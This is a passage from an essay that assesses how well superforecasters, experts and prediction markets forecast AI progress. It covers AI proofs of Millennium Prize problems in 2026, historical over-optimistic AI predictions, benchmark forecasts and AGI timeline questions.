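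In July the same forecast had pointed to the 2040s. Anthropic then reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the share of a function's relevant zeros that mathematicians can prove obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. A Navier–Stokes result followed in September, and on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that each solved a known open problem. None of this made a proof by November likely, since a method that handles two thirds of the zeros may never reach the rest. But a well-informed forecast should be as likely to move later as earlier, and this one moved years earlier within four months and was still far too late.

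Claude's forecast was worse. When a user asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. At that rate, the median wait for a proof would be about 150 years. Mowshowitz thinks the biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as a clue, because people are more likely to ask about an imminent proof when one may already exist.

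Several smaller markets are relevant to the same events. The prices come from Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* and four Manifold markets: *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* and *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* The June price comes from Coinrithm, which copies prices from several platforms.

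| Question | Forecast | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 0.8% (Metaculus) | First half of 2025 or earlier | It did not |
| AI solves a Millennium problem before 2030 | 31% (Manifold) | July 2025 | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 |
| Riemann hypothesis by 2028 | No proof 75%, human and AI together 20%, AI alone 3% (Manifold) | February 2026 | Human and AI together, November 2026 |
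| AI solves one of 129 listed conjectures before 2027 | 29% (Manifold) | April 2026 | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |
| OpenAI is first to prove the Riemann hypothesis, before 2027 | 3% (Manifold) | April 2026 | Anthropic was first |
| AI settles the Riemann hypothesis before 2035 | 41.9% (Manifold) | June 2026 | November 2026 |

The only near-certain forecasts in the table are the 0.8% and the 3%, and in both cases "no" was right. The 3% was for OpenAI, and "no" was right because a rival reached the milestone first, which most traders betting against OpenAI probably didn't expect. Traders were otherwise doubtful but not certain, and a 31% chance before 2030 looks much better than the researchers' forecast of 2054. The Manifold markets were tiny, though, with only 24 people trading on the 129 conjectures.

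### Rules that may rescue a wrong "no"

Some of these forecasts may still score as correct. FRI's panel asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland noticed that the answer depended on recognition by the Clay Institute, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. He therefore gave 2% for 2027, with 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

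Two years from September 2026 is September 2028, so his 98% "no" for 2027 will almost certainly be correct, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027 and calls that "woefully off", but if he was answering the panel's question, his forecast will probably still score well.

The 2030 answer is also in doubt. Mayland points out that the Clay Institute took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the one Millennium Problem that humans had solved, and the same delay now would run to 2033. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute has already stated that a computer check alone does not meet its rules and that mathematicians must also understand the proof. Claude's explanation of it runs to more than 250,000 pages. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem*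 (2024) has different requirements, including a system "operating independently" and a peer-reviewed paper. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035 in June 2026, and part of that delay may reflect the time journals take to publish rather than the difficulty of the mathematics.

### Why the misses point the same way

A company can postpone its own launch, but it can't postpone a capability milestone that any of several laboratories could reach. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of proving a theorem this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A forecaster who considers only the leading laboratory will estimate 10%. This is the opposite of the error with bills, which can be unlikely to become law even when each step is likely.

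Forecasters may have given too little weight to inside opinion about the Millennium problems. At the start of 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. A rival did so about 20 months later. Mayland called the remark the biggest influence on his forecast, although he had to decide whether it was hyperbole. His 40% for 2030 was about twice the median for both experts (20.4%) and superforecasters (20.5%). He suspected that many of the others had not seen the remark or had read the Clay rules more strictly.

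Past rates also pulled the forecasts down. Between 2000 and 2025, mathematicians solved one of the seven problems, or about one per 150 problem-years. At that rate, the chance of solving at least one of the remaining six in the five years to the end of 2030 is about 18%. The panel's medians are close to this, as if AI made hardly any difference. The match may be a coincidence, because the Clay rules could have offset whatever the panel added for AI. Mayland distrusted the record as a guide and thought his forecast was more likely to be too low than too high.

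Forecasters also consult the same few charts and benchmarks. The agreement between experts and superforecasters, at 20.4% and 20.5%, may therefore be no better evidence of accuracy than the agreement among the Wisconsin polls was. If forecasters all extend the same curve and progress outpaces it, their forecasts will all be too slow on every question.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

Since the start of the field, individuals have often made the opposite error, expecting AI to reach milestones that it then missed. The dates before 2000 come from the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026). AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers predictions by Hinton, Amodei, Altman and Musk, and *2025 in AI predictions* covers those by Taelin and McLau.

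| Forecaster | What AI would do | By |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | Become world chess champion | 1968 |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Do any work that a person can | 1985 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 | Match an average person's general intelligence | 1978 |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Have humanlike abilities | About 2010 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Make radiologists obsolete | 2021 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Write 90% of code | 2025 |
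| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Join the workforce as agents | 2025 |
| Elon Musk | Be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 |
| Victor Taelin | Reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) | End of 2025 |
| Aidan McLau | Solve a Millennium problem (60% chance) | 2025 |

All ten deadlines passed without the event, some by a wide margin. A computer became chess champion in 1997, 29 years after Simon and Newell's date. McLau's date was about eight months too early, while the median researcher's date in the December 2024 survey was about 28 years too late. Yet a score for the 2025 deadline penalises McLau and rewards anyone who was sure the event would not happen by then. A confident "no" is usually safe over a short period even when the forecaster expects the event in the wrong decade, which is one reason such errors can go unnoticed for years.

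Only McLau's forecast came with a probability, so the others can't show whether the forecasters were overconfident. The lists are also skewed, because one collects only errors and the other picks the five loudest predictions. One of those five, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true by September 2026. The State of AI Report's full record is a fairer sample. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders expect within six months takes six to 18 months. Simon's and Minsky's forecasts would need a far larger correction.

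The scenario *AI 2027*, which imagined a very rapid takeoff, has been too fast on some measures and too slow on others. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, estimates that the world is moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in the scenario. At that rate, developments expected to take a year have taken 13 to 17 months. But the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

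Forecasters have also been too optimistic about technology that has to be built and installed. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected AI to have little effect on national output and employment by now. So the groups that underestimated how quickly AI models would improve did not underestimate every kind of technological change.

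Self-driving cars will test this soon. They made 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024. FRI's experts expected 7.3% in 2027, which would require the share to triple every year. Mayland thought regulation and manufacturing would hold back growth and expected 2.2%, which would require the share only to double every year.

### Have the errors shrunk since 2025?

One-year forecasts were fairly good in 2025. In Epoch AI's survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though o3 had already raised the score from 2% to 24% before the forecast was made. Forecasters expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6%. They expected 62% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and the result was 82%. The forecasts for OSWorld and Cybench were both clearly too low.

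The next year's forecasts don't look better. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, FRI's panel forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and about nine tenths of the experts'.

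Some evidence suggests that people are adjusting. Todd corrected his two habits by the end of 2025 and reports that his forecasts have been more accurate since. FRI asked the same people in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Experts' ratings rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. Superforecasters moved toward the group that had been less wrong about AI, though both groups could still be wrong.

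In the week after the Riemann proof, the price on Kalshi for a solution to P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. (The problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.) Traders' confidence that there would be no solution by then collapsed, although the problem is still open. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the rise an overreaction. He also thought the market's prices were inconsistent, with the 16% for a solution in the 37 days left in 2026 too high and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low. A sudden jump after years of slow updating does not necessarily mean that forecasters have become better calibrated.

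The forecasts for AGI have not yet resolved, and they are hard to compare. FRI's experts expected AGI in 2050 and its superforecasters in 2047, assuming it comes before 2100. But their question requires most of the panel to agree that an affordable system outperforms top professionals in nearly all desk work. Traders on Manifold were evenly split on whether AGI would come before 2036. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI the following year at 11% to 15%, according to The Information.

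The 2022 tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question is still open, and the answer depends on Bostrom's judgment as well as on AI progress.
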